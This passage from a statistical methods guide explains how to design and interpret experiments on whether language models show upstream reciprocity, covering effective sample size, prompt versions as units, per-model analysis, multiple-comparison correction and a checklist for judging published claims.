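Here m is the number of answers to each prompt, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 answers to 350 prompts designed to elicit flattery or agreement. The correlation was 0.171 and the design effect 5.15, so the answers were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones.

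A tester can do better by writing many versions of the prompt and using every version in every arm. The comparison is then made within each version, so anything that makes a version generous or stingy in both arms cancels out. What remains is that being helped may matter more in some versions than in others. If the true effect varies between versions with a standard deviation τ, and the tester runs each of V versions K times per arm, then

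standard error = √{(τ² + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / K) / V}

This example again uses rates of 55% and 60%, and assumes that the effect varies by 10 points between versions. The table shows three ways to allocate the same 500 runs per arm.

| Versions | Runs of each version per arm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 5.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 3.4 points |
| 500 | 1 | 3.2 points |

Even unlimited runs of five versions would leave a standard error of 4.5 points. Miller makes the same point about test questions, where more answers to a question hardly help once repetition has made the noise within it small. The version should therefore be the unit of analysis. The tester calculates the difference between the helped and observer rates in each version, then uses the average and spread of those differences.

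The ordinary formulas become unreliable with few versions. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum and puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, doubts that any single cut-off suits all designs. Either way, five versions are too few. Even if being helped raised giving in all five, an exact test that treats each version as equally likely to go up or down would give p = 0.06.

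Agents that interact also count as a single unit. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had groups of eight copies of a model discuss a budget for 30 rounds. The agents answered a short personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after the discussion. Their answers moved about 0.18 points more per trait than those of copies that had the same instructions but no discussion. Agents that spent the same number of model calls writing alone also shifted, and the additional effect of having partners was not statistically significant. But the eight agents in a group share a history whatever caused the shift, so Zheng and colleagues count the group as one observation. A tester who lets copies play A, B and C in a live population should do the same.

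### What a new version has to change

Versions should differ in ways that could plausibly change the answer. The tester can vary the names of the plants, the wording, the order of events and options, the cover story, and the numbers of cartridges and days. Choosing the combinations at random prevents any one name from always appearing with the same payoffs. Within a version, the arms must differ only in the facts that define them.

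A slightly edited prompt may not count as a new unit. According to *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025), near-duplicate prompts add little information beyond the first. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their answers as one unit. If a tester writes ten cover stories and paraphrases each five times, the cautious count is ten units. Paraphrases are still useful because they show whether the result depends on exact wording. Lin cites work in which models' moral judgements changed when "Case 1" became "(A)".

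Payoffs deserve particular attention because rescaling the penalties alone changed cooperation in Han and colleagues' game. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the ten payoff scales, but Grok 4.20's varied widely and followed no simple pattern. Grok cooperated 81% of the time with the original penalties, 63% when they were halved, 65% when they were multiplied by 100 and about 87% when they were multiplied by 1,000.

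Even if every arm uses the same scale, the gap between arms may be specific to that scale. A tester who finds a 5-point gap with 13 cartridges doesn't know how large the gap would be with 130.

### Models that always or never give

A shipping rate of 60% can mean that the model is undecided in every version, or that it always ships in 60% of versions and never in the rest. In the second case, repeated runs of a version are nearly identical, so ρ is close to 1 and the effective sample size is close to the number of versions. Being helped also can't raise the shipping rate in versions where the model already ships every time.

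Such all-or-nothing behaviour is common in some models. In Han and colleagues' ten-round games, Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice in every round in 8.6% of cases, while Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 did so in about 60%. The tester should therefore report the spread of rates across versions as well as the average.

If a model ships in 500 of 500 runs in both arms, the usual formula gives a difference of zero and a standard error of zero. The test could not have detected a rise, so this result is not the very precise evidence against reciprocity that it appears to be. Running the no-event arm alone first, as recommended earlier, should catch this problem.

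Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, makes this worse. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise ship in 60% of runs of a version may ship in all of them. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If the model answers in one word without written reasoning, and the software reports the probability of each word, the tester can use the probability of SHIP instead of sampling hundreds of answers.

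### One model at a time

Averaging over models can hide how individual models behave. In Han and colleagues' study of five models, cooperation tended to move in opposite directions for six of the ten pairs of models as the payoff scale changed. The five-model average varied by 15 points across the scales, while individual models varied by 25 points on average. Running more games would have made the average more precise, but it still wouldn't have described any of the models better.

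The same could happen with help. If being helped raises giving by 12 points in two models and lowers it by 8 in three others, the average change is zero. Researchers therefore need to analyse each model separately before averaging. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than about five models as descriptions of those models, because so few models can't support a claim about language models in general.

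Providers can also change a model without announcing it. Running trials from all arms in a mixed, random order stops such a change from affecting only one arm.

### Comparisons fixed in advance

Six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If the tester runs them all and reports the most impressive one, the chance of a false positive is well above 5%. The problem grows with every extra prompt, model and way of reading the answers, all of which are easy to try. Lin advises naming one or a few main comparisons before collecting data, labelling everything else exploratory, and disclosing prompts that the tester tried and abandoned.

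For upstream reciprocity, the main comparison should be between the helped and observer conditions. If there are several main comparisons, Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive among them. With three, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, applies the method to every pair so that users can't correct for only the pairs they want to report.

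Suppose the tester in the worked example had planned three comparisons. Observer against windfall passes because its p-value of 0.011 is below 0.017. Helped against observer fails because its p-value of 0.11 is above 0.025, and the label swap (p = 0.52) therefore fails too. The tester can report that watching a gift increased giving compared with a windfall, but not that being helped increased it further.

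The plan should also specify how to handle unreadable replies. Han and colleagues asked again up to twice, then recorded a defection. If 4% of replies in the observer arm were unreadable and none in the helped arm, counting them as STORE would lower that arm's 55% rate to about 53% and create a 2-point gap.

### Judging a published claim

A reader can check a claim of upstream reciprocity in a language model with these questions:

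- Could the agent tell that the new recipient was not its earlier benefactor, and did the researchers check?
- Could anyone reward the agent later for helping?
- Did agents in the control arms gain as much, and hold as much when they decided, as helped agents did?
- Is there an observer arm, and did the researchers compare the helped arm with it directly?
- Does the effect survive when the labels swap meanings and when a paraphrase removes the words the agent could repeat?
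- Did the researchers vary the tone separately from the help?
- If the agent acted in the first encounter, did the analysis hold its own move fixed?
- How many different prompt versions did the study use, and does the standard error depend on that number or on the number of answers?
- Does the study report each model separately, with a baseline that left room for giving to rise?
- Did the researchers choose the main comparison before seeing the data, and do they report every arm?
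- Do they give the model version, dates, settings, full prompts and unreadable replies for each arm?

A study that fails one of these checks may still support a narrower claim. Lin suggests naming a result after the behaviour measured unless there is evidence for more, so even the strongest pattern below doesn't justify saying that the agent felt grateful.

| Pattern of results | Wording it permits |
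|---|---|
| More giving after help than after refusal, with no other arms | "Agents gave more after help than after a refusal." |
| Helped and windfall arms both above no event, with little difference between them | "Agents gave more after a gain, whether or not anyone had helped them." |
| Helped arm above observer arm, but the gap disappears when the labels are swapped | "The effect depended on the labels, so copying may explain it." |
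| Observer arm above windfall arm, with a narrow interval around zero for helped against observer | "Agents gave more after reading about a gift, and being the one helped made little further difference." |
| Observer arm above windfall arm, with a wide interval for helped against observer, as in the worked example | "Agents gave more after reading about a gift. The test was too small to show whether being helped added anything." |
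| Nearly everyone or nearly no one gives in every arm | "The test could not have detected an effect." |
| Helped arm above observer arm across many prompt versions, with the gap surviving the label, wording and tone controls | "In these situations, being helped made this model more likely to help a stranger, which is evidence of upstream reciprocity." |
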